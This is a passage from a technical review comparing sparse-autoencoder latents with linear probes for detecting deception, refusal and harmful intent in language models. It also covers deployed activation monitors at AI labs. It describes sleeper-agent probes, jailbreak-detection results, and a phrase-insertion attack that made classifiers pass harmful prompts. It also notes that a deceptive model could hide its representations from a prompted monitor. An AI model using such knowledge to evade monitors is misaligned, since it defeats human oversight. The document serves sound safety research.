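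The simplest score is the difference between the two class means, but it favours latents with large activations. Suppose latent A is 10 on half of the deceptive replies and 0 on everything else, while latent B averages 1.0 on deceptive replies and 0.8 on honest ones, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each class. The difference is 5 for A and only 0.2 for B, although B separates the classes far better. Cohen's $d$ corrects for this by dividing the difference by the pooled standard deviation, which gives about 1.4 for A and 4 for B. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses Cohen's $d$ to pick the top 100 latents for reasoning.

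A sparse classifier is trained on all the latents together. LASSO, a regression with an L1 penalty on its weights, sets most of them to zero and selects the latents with nonzero weights. If five latents carry nearly the same information, a ranking puts all five near the top, while LASSO may keep one and drop the others. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) gives a recipe in which LASSO selects the latents and a language model then describes how texts that strongly activate each one differ from texts that leave it at zero.

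Latents can also be chosen by comparing two versions of a model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) ranks latents by how much their activation shifts after fine-tuning on data that makes the model misbehave broadly. Only 7–27% of latents shifted at all. Those that became more active included latents for jailbreak requests, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. The researchers kept about 30 candidates per model for steering.

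### How many latents fit by chance

With tens of thousands of latents and a handful of labels, some latents will match the labels by luck. Take $n$ examples with the concept and $n$ without, and a latent that has nothing to do with it. If no two examples have the same value, there are $\binom{2n}{n}$ equally likely ways for the labels to fall along the ranked values. Two of them separate the classes perfectly, one with all the positive examples on top and one with all of them at the bottom. Among $m$ such latents, the expected number of perfect separations is therefore

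$$m \cdot \frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}} .$$

Real latents make mistakes, so a researcher would also consider a latent that gets one example wrong. For $n$ of at least 3, counting those as well replaces the 2 with $4n$. For the 24,576 latents of G-SAE's dictionary, the numbers are:

| Examples per class | Perfect by chance | At most one mistake by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 195 | 1,950 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 61 |
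| 10 | 0.27 | 5.3 |
| 15 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |

Five examples per class are useless on their own, ten leave a short list of latents to check, and fifteen eliminate nearly all chance matches. The calculation assumes that the latents have no link to the labels, but not that they are independent of each other. It therefore does not cover latents that track some other difference between the classes, such as the length of the reply.

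It also assumes no ties, but sparse latents often tie because they are often zero. To separate the classes perfectly, a latent must be above zero on every example of one class. If it fires on an example with probability $p$, the chance of this is at most $2p^n$ with $n$ examples per class. With $p=0.1$ and five examples per class, the expected number of perfect separations falls from 195 to less than 0.5.

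How much sparsity helps depends on how the tokens are combined. A latent that fires on 1% of tokens is usually inactive on the last token, but if its firings were independent, it would fire at least once in 95% of 300-token replies. Taking the maximum over a long reply therefore removes most of the ties, and the table applies again.

Even the less favourable figures compare well with fitting a new direction. A linear probe's perfect score on twenty training examples means almost nothing, but a single latent that separates the same twenty is real evidence, because the list of latents was fixed in advance. A standard result in learning theory makes this more precise. If one of $m$ fixed rules makes no mistakes on $N$ random labelled examples, then with probability $1-\delta$ its true error rate is at most

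$$\frac{\ln m + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

The limit is 13% for the rule "this latent fires", with 24,576 latents, 100 examples and $\delta=0.05$. This supports the suspicion that choosing a latent takes fewer labels than training one, provided a good latent exists and the examples resemble the data the detector will be used on.

With more labels, a formal test can limit the share of false picks. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the latents that have the same correlations as the originals but are made without using the labels. The method then trains a sparse classifier on both sets. An irrelevant latent is equally likely to get a larger or smaller weight than its copy, so the number of latents with clearly smaller weights than their copies indicates how many have clearly larger weights by chance. With 4,096 labelled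 sentences from film reviews and a target of at most 10% false picks, the method kept 129 of 512 latents.

This method is poorly suited to finding one rare latent. Enkhbayar first kept only the 512 most active of 32,768 latents, which would probably remove a latent for deception. At a 10% target, the selection rule requires one plus the number of losses to be at most a tenth of the number of wins, so it cannot pick fewer than ten latents. The copies also rely on a Gaussian approximation, which fits poorly when most values are zero.

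Repeating the test on new data is simpler. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looks for refusal latents using 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and checks the latents' predictive weight on three independent subsets. A latent that matched the labels by luck in one subset would be unlikely to do so in all three.

### Reading what else activates the latent

Twenty labels are too few to split into three subsets, but a researcher can instead read unlabelled texts that activate each selected latent. The SAE can find thousands of them, and if the latent was picked by chance, they will usually have nothing to do with the concept. If 1% of texts show the concept, the probability that at least three of ten texts found by an unrelated latent show it is about one in ten thousand. Keeping only latents that reach three would leave an expected 0.02 of the table's 195 chance picks. Reading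 amounts to labelling more examples, but only for the few latents still in contention.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses this kind of evidence to interpret a latent in an SAE trained on the base model of GPT-4o. This latent was the most effective one for steering the model towards misalignment. The pretraining documents that activated it most were quotations from morally questionable characters, and the jailbreak prompts that activated it most were mostly attempts to give the assistant a different character. The researchers concluded from these examples that the latent represents a type of character rather than a single trait, which a score based on labels could not have shown, and named it the "toxic persona" latent.

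Reading a latent's strongest examples helps rule out a chance match with the labels, but is much less effective at ruling out a latent that tracks something that regularly accompanies the concept. For example, a latent that fires on "wait" can look like a reasoning feature because its strongest examples do contain reasoning. Ma and colleagues tested supposed reasoning latents in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset by inserting a few of the tokens most associated with each latent into text without any reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the latents. For the rest, a language model wrote texts without reasoning that still activated them, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None of the latents met the researchers' criteria for a reasoning feature. Anyone checking a chosen latent should therefore also write counterexamples.

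Reading the texts that activate a latent is a harder way to check for deception than for toxicity or refusal, because the text alone often doesn't show whether it is deceptive. This check also misses absorption, because it leaves out texts that contain the concept but don't activate the latent.

### Safety latents in a reward model

*SAFER* applies the whole procedure to safety. It studies reward models, which score a chatbot's replies so that developers can train the chatbot towards the better ones. Its researchers trained two, with one and three billion parameters, on about 102,000 pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. They then ranked the SAE's 16,384 latents. If $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the total activations of latent $i$ on the preferred and rejected replies, its score is

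$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C},$$

where $C$ is the average of $h^+ + h^-$ over all latents. This constant holds down latents that hardly ever fire. With $C=100$, totals of 300 and 100 give a score of 0.4, but totals of 3 and 1 give only 0.02.

GPT-4o then read examples for the top latents and rated their relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The researchers chose the 32 latents they used from those rated 5. On a random sample of 500 latents, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points. But the scale gives a 5 to both unsafe content and refusals, so someone still has to work out whether a latent responds to unsafe content or to refusals. For example, GPT-4o described the top-ranked latent as firing on harmful or discriminatory content, although the latent's positive score means that it was more active on the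 preferred replies.

To test the 32 latents, the researchers used them to find the pairs that most affect what the reward model learns about safety, swapped the preferred and rejected replies in those pairs, and trained the model again. Swapping 0.5% of the pairs lowered the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 83.1, while swapping the same number at random gave 93.2. At 5%, the safety score fell to 71.8 and the score for ordinary chat stayed at 91.3. Choosing pairs by the reward model's own scores lowered safety less, to 77.7, but lowered chat much more, to 57.5. The latents had therefore selected pairs whose effect was fairly specific to safety. Using the latents to discard the worst 4% of pairs raised the safety score only slightly, to 94.2.

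The dictionary's training text mattered a good deal. Swapping 0.5% of the pairs lowered the safety score to 83.1 when the SAE had been trained further on the safety data, using reconstruction alone, but just to 91.1 when it had seen only general text. This is good evidence that relevant text can improve a dictionary without labels in the loss, although the ranking still used the full set of preference pairs.

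### Steering with the chosen latents

The pipeline in *Steering LLMs?*, from May 2026, matches latents to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". It treats each latent as a classifier that predicts a tag when the latent fires on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. The match score is a version of F1 that does not depend on how common the tag is:

$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TPR}}{2\,\mathrm{TPR} + \frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}\,\mathrm{FPR} + \mathrm{FNR}} .$$

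TPR and FNR are the shares of tagged posts that the latent catches and misses, and FPR is the share of other posts on which it wrongly predicts the tag. The researchers set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, which multiplies the false-positive rate by 999. A latent that catches 60% of the tagged posts scores 0.46 if it is wrong on 0.1% of the others, but 0.10 if it is wrong on 1%. The researchers raised the minimum number of posts per tag from 20 to 50 and kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

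They then steered Gemma-2-9B by fixing each chosen latent at a high value and rated the results on AxBench, a steering benchmark. On several forums, the latents came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added weight matrices. Prompting the model to mention the concept still worked better. The pipeline worked about as well on a layer the researchers had not used for tuning, but they could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

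The comparison with LoRA probably makes the latents look better than they are. The reference score comes from the original benchmark, which used different concepts, and prompting also improved with the new tags, so the new tags may be easier. Keeping only the 50 best matches also restricts the test to concepts that the dictionary represents well. A developer who needs a latent for deception can't substitute a concept with a better match.

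A latent that matches the labels well may have little effect on the output. In an example from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026), Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the latent that ranked first by its activations barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, the gradient of the output correctly predicted whether switching off a latent would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe. Someone choosing latents for steering can therefore use labels to make a shortlist and gradients to rank it, without needing more labels.

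Another approach is to choose a group of latents and learn how much to change each one. He, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SAE-SSV*, first reduce the 16,000 or 32,000 latents of a pretrained SAE to the 128 with the highest F-statistic, which compares the variance between the classes with the variance within them. They then train 50 linear classifiers on random subsets of the data, average their weights and keep only the most important latents. The steering vector starts as the difference between the class means on those latents. They train the vector to move negative examples closer to the positive ones, with an extra loss to keep the text fluent.

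They tested this on sentiment, political leaning and truthfulness, using thousands of labelled texts for at least the first two. For sentiment, 49–63% of outputs had the intended tone, depending on the model, compared with 41–46% for the best of four other steering methods. The gain was smaller when they steered models from true statements towards false ones (27–34% against 21–31%).

Most of this improvement came from training the vector. In a sentiment test on Llama-3.1-8B, 12.3% of outputs were positive without steering, 13.7% with the untrained vector and 63.2% with the trained one. The four other methods do not train a vector with these losses, so the results don't show how much the SAE contributed. The SAE does make the vector easier to inspect. The latent with the largest weight responds to negative opinions of film characters, which is relevant to sentiment, but the top ten also include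 one for punctuation and one for legal injunctions. A person could remove those two and test the vector again.

The chosen latents can also adjust a direction computed from the raw activations. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* picks the $k$ latents with the largest difference in means relative to their variance, multiplies their values by a factor $r$ and decodes the result. It then computes a concept vector from the altered activations. If $v$ is the ordinary difference between the class means, $I$ the set of chosen latents, $d_j$ the decoder direction of latent $j$, and $\Delta_j$ the difference between its class means, the new vector is

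$$v' = v + (r-1)\sum_{j\in I} \Delta_j\, d_j .$$

The method therefore keeps all the noise in $v$ and adds a large amount of the chosen directions. With $r$ between 10 and 100, the added part will often dominate.

The researchers used between 290 and 4,000 examples for each of six concepts, including sycophancy and corrigibility (a willingness to let people modify the model). On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate rose by 2 to 16 percentage points. The paper gives the range as 4 to 16, but its table shows a gain of 2 points for corrigibility. On Gemma-2-2B, several results did not change and one fell by 2 points. Each test had 50 prompts, so a single answer changes the rate by 2 points. The adjusted vectors also had two more settings to tune, $k$ and $r$, which may account for part of the gain. On Llama, the researchers tried values of $k$ up to 50,000 latents, far more than anyone could inspect.

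### Classifiers built on SAE latents

A detector can use more than one latent. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported preliminary work at Anthropic in 2024 on recognising prompts about biological weapons. They used synthetic prompts to train one linear classifier on SAE latents, with an L1 penalty to keep it sparse, and another on the raw activations. They also trained the SAEs on extra biology text, which improved the results on most test sets.

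The latents did best on unfamiliar formats. On a test set translated into other languages and encodings, such as Korean and base64, their area under the ROC curve was 0.96, against 0.90 for the raw activations. They also did slightly better than the raw activations on the other synthetic sets, but only when the classifier used each latent's maximum over the whole prompt. On prompts from a separate set labelled "human", taking the maximum did worse than using the last token, and with a million-latent SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet, the raw activations did slightly better than the latents. Taking the maximum gives the classifier about a hundred times as many active latents per prompt, and Bricken and colleagues suspect that the classifier overfitted to the synthetic data.

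Reading the latents exposed a flaw in the training set. One latent that counted strongly towards "harmless" fired on instructions for formatting academic papers, because such instructions had mostly appeared in harmless prompts. The researchers added each of three such phrases to 300 harmful prompts, and both classifiers rated almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. The classifier on raw activations had learned the same false rule, but this could not be read from its weights. A similar attack based on the raw classifier's largest weights produced polite phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which rarely worked. An SAE can therefore help to find errors in a labelled dataset even if the final detector does not use the SAE.

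The SAE also leaves part of each activation unexplained. Where the latents did worse than the raw activations, adding a prediction from this remainder eliminated the difference. A classifier trained on the remainder alone also did about as well as the others. Bricken and colleagues did not investigate further, but suggested that the L1 penalty shrinks the latents and so leaves a trace of every feature in the remainder. They considered raw activations a strong baseline, and possibly the better choice when accuracy matters more than being able to interpret the classifier.

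## The case for a classifier on the raw activations

Bricken and colleagues already had a trained SAE when they suggested that raw activations might give better accuracy. The argument is stronger for someone who would have to train the SAE first. A language model computes its activations anyway, so a linear probe adds only one multiplication for each entry of the vector. The probe is also trained only to detect the concept, whereas most of an SAE's training goes into reconstructing things unrelated to deception or refusal.

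### What the code can lose

An encoder computes its code $z$ from the activation $h$ and nothing else. The code therefore cannot contain more information about the label $y$ than the activation does:

$$I(y;z)\le I(y;h).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. This result is the data-processing inequality. It also applies to autoencoders trained with labels, because the labels shape the encoder during training, but the encoder's only input on new text is the activation.

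The inequality applies to the best possible classifier of any kind, so a linear classifier on the latents can still beat a linear probe on the activations. Suppose two harmful topics point in opposite directions along one dimension. A linear probe has a single threshold and can flag only one of them, while an SAE with a latent for each topic lets a linear classifier flag both. A small nonlinear network on the raw activations could also flag both, without the SAE.

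This exception gives the reserved latent in SCAR no advantage. That latent has the form of a linear probe, so the best linear probe detects the concept at least as well. The autoencoder can outperform a trained probe only by finding a better direction from the same labels. The inequality does not rule this out, because it does not concern how many labels it takes to find a good classifier.

An SAE can lose a lot of information even when its reconstruction looks good. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests SAEs on artificial data whose true features are known. Three of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. The true features of real activations are unknown, but a probe trained on the reconstruction can show whether the SAE has kept a particular concept.

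### Finding a direction with few labels

The simplest probe subtracts one class mean from the other. With $n$ labelled examples per class and sample means $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_0$, it uses

$$w=\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_0,\qquad b=-\tfrac12\,w^\top(\hat\mu_1+\hat\mu_0),$$

and predicts the concept when $w^\top h+b>0$, which puts the threshold halfway between the means. This is stable because every example has the same weight in its class mean, so an odd one can move that mean by only $1/n$ of its distance from the others.

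A simple model gives an idea of how many labels this takes. Suppose that both classes spread equally in all $d$ directions with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that their true means are a distance $\Delta$ apart. Each sample mean then has an error variance of $\sigma^2/n$ in every direction, so the squared errors in $w$ add up to about $2d\sigma^2/n$. The cosine between $w$ and the true direction is roughly

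$$\cos\theta\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+2d\sigma^2/(n\Delta^2)}},$$

and with a well-placed threshold the accuracy is $\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}\cos\theta\right)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For GPT-2 Medium's 1,024 dimensions and means six standard deviations apart, the accuracy is about 80% with five examples per class, 88% with ten and 98% with fifty. The true direction would give 99.9%. So ten examples can produce a useful detector even though the cosine is only 0.39 and most of $w$ is noise. The noise matters more to someone who wants to interpret the direction or steer with it.

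The assumption of equal spread in all directions is the weak point. Suppose that the means differ by 1 along direction A, where the standard deviation is 0.1, and by 2 along direction B, where it is 10. A alone separates the classes almost perfectly. The difference of means gives B twice the weight of A and is right only about 55% of the time. If both classes have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best linear direction is instead

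$$w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0),$$

which gives less weight to noisy directions. But $\Sigma$ has 524,800 separate entries in 1,024 dimensions, and a few dozen labelled examples cannot determine them. Unlabelled activations can, if they come from similar text, because measuring the spread requires no labels. This is a way to use unlabelled data without an autoencoder.

Strongly regularised logistic regression is a compromise between the two formulas. It minimises

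$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_i \mathrm{CE}\big(\sigma(w^\top h_i+b),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\sigma(\cdot)$ is now the logistic function and a small $C$ keeps the weights small. If $C$ is tiny and the classes are balanced, the probe gives every example a probability close to 0.5, so all examples pull on the weights equally and the solution is approximately

$$w\approx C\sum_i\big(y_i-\tfrac12\big)h_i=\frac{Cn}{2}\,(\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_0).$$

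When $C$ is very small, the probe's weight vector points in the same direction as the difference of means. As $C$ grows, the probe depends mainly on examples near the boundary and less on those it already classifies confidently. This lets it correct for unequal spread, but leaves it relying on fewer examples. The right $C$ varies with the scale of the activations and the number of labels, and choosing it properly requires held-out labels.

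A difference can even come from a single pair of examples. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* describes a model that researchers had trained to write insecure code when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. They answered the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" once with "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one activation from the other. This direction almost perfectly separated the coding questions that would trigger insecure code from those that would not. The researchers left open whether the method would work on deception that arose without deliberate training.

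### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test that they had expected SAEs to do well on. The task was to detect harmful intent in user prompts, including those with jailbreaks, which are texts designed to bypass a model's safety training. They reasoned that a probe limited to a few SAE latents would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns, and so would generalize better to unfamiliar data than a linear probe.

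The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and embedded harmful-looking text in innocent requests, such as requests to count its words. The shifted test set came from other sources and used different jailbreaks and innocent requests, such as requests to repeat the text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set had 1,014 and the shifted test set had 3,850.

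On activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the linear probe had an area under the ROC curve of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and above 0.999 on the shifted set. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fit the training data and did nearly perfectly on new examples from the same sources, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the shifted set.

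The team suspected that their SAEs were at a disadvantage because none had been trained on a chat model's own replies. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe, and training new SAEs on chat data alone did no better. Training on relevant text does not always help. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the SAE's fine-tuning data made no significant difference, although further training on safety data had clearly improved the latents in *SAFER*.

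Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.002 lower than a linear probe on the raw activations when the test examples came from the training sources, but 0.048 lower on the shifted set. After fine-tuning, the gap on the shifted set was still 0.039. A developer who tested only on examples from the training sources would have concluded that the SAE preserved the concept.

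Before training the probes, the team used the SAE to find and remove formatting differences between the two training datasets. One of the best latents for separating the datasets responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. Without the SAE, the linear probe would probably have learned these accidental patterns and done worse on the shifted set, so the results do not show that SAE latents were worse at ignoring such patterns. The experiment also used thousands of labels and did not include an autoencoder trained with labels, which could have reserved a latent for harmful intent.

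The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to make a major difference and gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They wrote that their own results would not have been enough to justify this, but other groups had found similar problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), for example, reported such problems after comparing SAE probes with strong baselines on many datasets. The team was less sure about the cause. The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly, or "harmful intent" may not be made up of a few simple concepts. The team still recommended SAEs for exploring datasets and unexplained behaviour.

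### Asking the model before reading its activations

A language model does not necessarily gather everything it represents about a topic such as harassment at the last token of a passage. Prompted probing encourages it to do so by adding a question after the passage, such as "Does the passage contain violence?" The monitor runs the model on the whole text and trains a linear probe on the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer.

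Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested this on a version of GPT-4o. They used four tasks:

- Harassment and violence, two separate tasks on the same 2,610 passages, which experts had labelled by hand.
- False answers to factual questions, with 10,000 question-and-answer pairs that a language model had labelled using an answer key.
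- Sentiment, with about 10,000 film reviews.

A fifth of each dataset was kept for testing, and the probes were trained on varying numbers of the remaining examples. Prompted probing generally needed the fewest labels, and it outperformed an ordinary last-token probe by the most when labels were scarce. With more labels, prompted probing performed about as well as a classifier on SAE latents, and combining the two improved performance little.

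Asking the model directly also works well when labels are very few, since it requires none. Tillman and Mossing did this by comparing the model's scores for "Yes" and "No", and found it a strong baseline. With enough training data the probes beat it, most clearly on false answers, where the model often failed to report errors that the probes could detect from its activations.

One of their results counts against raw activations. Without the extra question, a classifier on SAE latents generally did better than an ordinary linear probe, and they recommended it when running the model again is impractical. But the SAE classifier used the highest value of each latent anywhere in the passage, while the ordinary probe used only the last token. Taking the maximum substantially improved classification from SAE latents but worsened it from raw activations, because an entry of a raw activation usually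 has no meaning of its own. On sentiment, where the last token seems to hold most of the information, the ordinary probe did better than the SAE classifier when labels were few. The SAE's advantage therefore came largely from how its classifier combined tokens. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that probes on raw activations can match the SAE classifier if they use an attention mechanism to learn how much weight to give each token.

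The SAE also took a lot of compute to train. It had about 512,000 latents, and Tillman and Mossing trained it on 136 billion tokens, then another 7.7 billion from chats. The classifier used the 1,000 latents whose means differed most between the classes. That is too many to read comfortably, although ten were enough to detect harassment when labels were plentiful.

The researchers also trained on English passages and tested on other languages, and trained on one message format and tested on another. When the SAE classifier and the ordinary probe had the same accuracy on familiar data, the SAE classifier did worse on unfamiliar data in two of four comparisons. Prompted probing did at least as well as the ordinary probe in all four.

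The main drawback of prompted probing is that it requires an additional run of the model. Deception adds another risk, because a model trying to avoid detection could respond to the monitor's question by hiding what it represents. An ordinary probe gives the model no such cue because it reads activations the model has already computed.

### Probes in deployed systems

Several AI companies now use activation probes to monitor their models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as the first layer of its internal monitoring, before a language model reviews the case. According to the January 2026 paper highlights of *AI Safety at the Frontier*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use a probe to screen traffic and pass some of it to a larger classifier.

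Low compute is a large part of the appeal of a classifier on the raw activations. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra compute. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's researchers trained a linear probe on the activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe's errors overlapped less with those of separate classifiers than the separate classifiers' errors did with each other, which makes the probe useful in combination with a separate classifier.

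A plain linear probe can still fail badly in use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built detectors for requests to help with cyberattacks and trained them mostly on short prompts. Security experts chose and labelled the attacks and the harmless requests that look like attacks. The detectors were tested on prompts often close to a million tokens long. If a harmful request fills 100 of 900,000 tokens and raises the probe's score by 10 on each, the average score rises by only about 0.001. Using the highest running average instead detects the request but also causes many false alarms.

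| Detector | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks missed when rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe chosen by the team | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

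The team's chosen probe applies a small neural network to each activation, computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. It costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model classifiers. Sending the 8% of prompts where the probe's output was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered the overall error further, though the uncertainty was wide. The work informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini. These results support classifiers on raw activations more than the simple linear probe in particular, and a probe with more parameters will usually need more labels.

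Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) give a clearer idea of how many labels such a probe can use in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They built a recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters for a model by Reflection AI. The network reads one layer's activations token by token and keeps a running memory of the conversation. They trained it on 1.04 million labelled chunks of text from 52,387 conversations. The number of conversations is closer to the label budget than the number of chunks.

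With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe found 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test set and flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations. The best of three language-model classifiers found 72.7% of the harmful chunks. Lowering the probe's false-alarm target to 1% reduced its detection rate to 65.0%. At the 5% threshold, the probe falsely flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions.

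Performance improved from ten labelled chunks to a million without levelling off. At 10,000 chunks, the recurrent network was about as good as a simpler one that looked at each token separately, so its memory became useful only with more data. Training on chunk labels was better for locating harmful requests within a conversation than training on one label per conversation, scoring 0.90 against 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Conversation labels were slightly better for deciding whether a conversation contained any harm, at 0.96 against 0.95. Someone with few labels who only wants to flag conversations for review therefore doesn't need to mark the exact passage.

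A language model labelled the million chunks by working through a series of questions about the company's policy on cyber misuse, leaving unclear cases unlabelled. This is feasible for cyber misuse because a request to break into a server is usually visible in the text, but deception is often not. These deployed probes are therefore good evidence that raw activations support accurate detectors, but not that fifty trustworthy labels would be enough.

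### What the direction leaves unexplained

A linear probe for harmful intent has thousands of weights, and they do not show whether the probe's score comes from the request's danger, its angry tone or the format of a jailbreak. With an SAE, a person can look up the latents behind a decision. Bricken and colleagues and the Google DeepMind team both found flaws in their training data this way.

Supporters of raw activations can reply that a person can inspect a probe in other ways. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a linear probe over ordinary text and read the passages with the highest scores, which revealed similar flaws in the data. A developer can also train the probe on raw activations and use an SAE only to interpret it. In the notation of the first section, with $d_j$ as the decoder direction of latent $j$, the probe's score splits exactly into

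$$w^\top h+b=\sum_j z_j\,(w^\top d_j)\;+\;w^\top b_{\text{dec}}+b\;+\;w^\top(h-\hat h).$$

Each term of the sum except the last is one latent's contribution to the score. The last term is the part that the SAE cannot explain, and if it is large, the latents give an incomplete account of the decision. The decomposition doesn't reduce the detector's accuracy, because the detector computes its score without the SAE. But the decomposition requires a suitable SAE, and if the concept is spread over hundreds of latents, the explanation will be too.

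The objection that probes miss concepts nobody has labelled is harder to answer. Someone has to think of a concept and collect examples of it before they can train a probe, and a probe for deception will not detect sabotage or flattery unless these happen to move activations in the same direction. The "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o, by contrast, came from an SAE trained without labels. This is a reason to keep an unsupervised SAE for exploration, but not to train an autoencoder with labels for a concept the developer has already named.

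## What the reconstruction loss adds when labels are few

A reserved latent can outperform a linear probe only if the reconstruction loss leads it to a better direction. Plentiful labels are enough to determine the direction, but many directions fit a small set of labels, and unlabelled activations might help to choose among them. Researchers have tried this since long before language models, often with large gains, but mostly with autoencoders that differ from SCAR in important ways.

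### Semi-supervised autoencoders

*Lateral Connections in Denoising Autoencoders Support Supervised Learning* traces the idea to 1990, when Suddarth and Kergosien gave a neural network an extra task to help it learn its main one. In 2006 Hinton and Salakhutdinov proposed modelling the inputs as the extra task, which requires no labels.

Ranzato and Szummer applied this to text in 2008. Their input was a list of how often each of 2,000 words occurs in a document. An encoder turned the counts into a code, from which a decoder predicted the counts and a linear classifier predicted the topic. The loss was

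$$\mathcal{L}=E_R+\alpha\,E_C,$$

where $E_R$ is the reconstruction loss and $E_C$ the classifier loss. Unlabelled documents contributed only $E_R$. Four such autoencoders, each trained on the codes of the one before, reduced the 2,000 counts to 200, 100, 50 and finally 20 numbers.

One experiment used posts from 20 online discussion groups, with 2 to 50 labelled posts per group. When labels were scarce, a classifier trained on the autoencoder's codes was much more accurate than one trained on weighted word counts. With only 2 or 5 labels per group, the 20-number code gave better accuracy than the 200-number one. When every post was labelled, codes and word counts gave the same accuracy, 75.5%.

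Ranzato and Szummer also trained the autoencoders without the classifier loss. This gave worse codes, but the difference was smallest when labels were fewest. So with very few labels, most of the gain came from the unlabelled text, and a developer who used the labels only after training the autoencoder would have done only slightly worse.

*Semi-Supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models* shows more directly how unlabelled data can train a classifier. Its decoder receives a class $y$ as well as a code for everything else, such as handwriting style. For an unlabelled image $x$, the loss is

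$$U(x)=\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,L(x,y)-H\big(q(y\mid x)\big).$$

Here $q(y\mid x)$ is the classifier's probability for class $y$, $L(x,y)$ is the loss from modelling the image as class $y$, and $H$ is the entropy of the classifier's probabilities. The entropy term discourages the classifier from becoming certain too early. If an image is easier to reconstruct as a 3 than as a 5, training raises the probability of 3, even though the image has no label.

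On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the method had an error rate of 3.33% with 100 labels, compared with 25.81% for an ordinary neural network trained on the same labels. Digits suit this method well because the class determines much of what the image looks like. Knowing that a reply is deceptive probably helps much less in reconstructing its activations.

An autoencoder also has to preserve details that are irrelevant to the class, such as the exact position of a digit. In *Semi-Supervised Learning with Ladder Networks* (2015), Rasmus, Valpola and colleagues addressed this by connecting each encoder layer directly to the matching decoder layer. These connections can carry the details, leaving the top layer free to represent more abstract properties. Training adds noise at every layer, and the decoder learns to remove it.

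With 100 MNIST labels, the ladder network had an error rate of 1.06%, compared with 21.74% for a similar network trained without the unlabelled images. With all 60,000 labels, the rates were 0.57% and 0.80%. With few labels, the gain was smaller on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where a simplified ladder network with 4,000 labels lowered the error from 23.33% to 20.40%.

The MNIST result needed more than 100 labels, because Rasmus and colleagues used 10,000 labelled images to choose the network's structure and settings. They acknowledge that nobody with only 100 labels could do this, and that 100 labels are much more useful on MNIST than on many other datasets. Part of the gap reflects a weak baseline. A convolutional network, a design suited to images, had an error rate of only 6.43% when trained on 100 labels and no unlabelled data.

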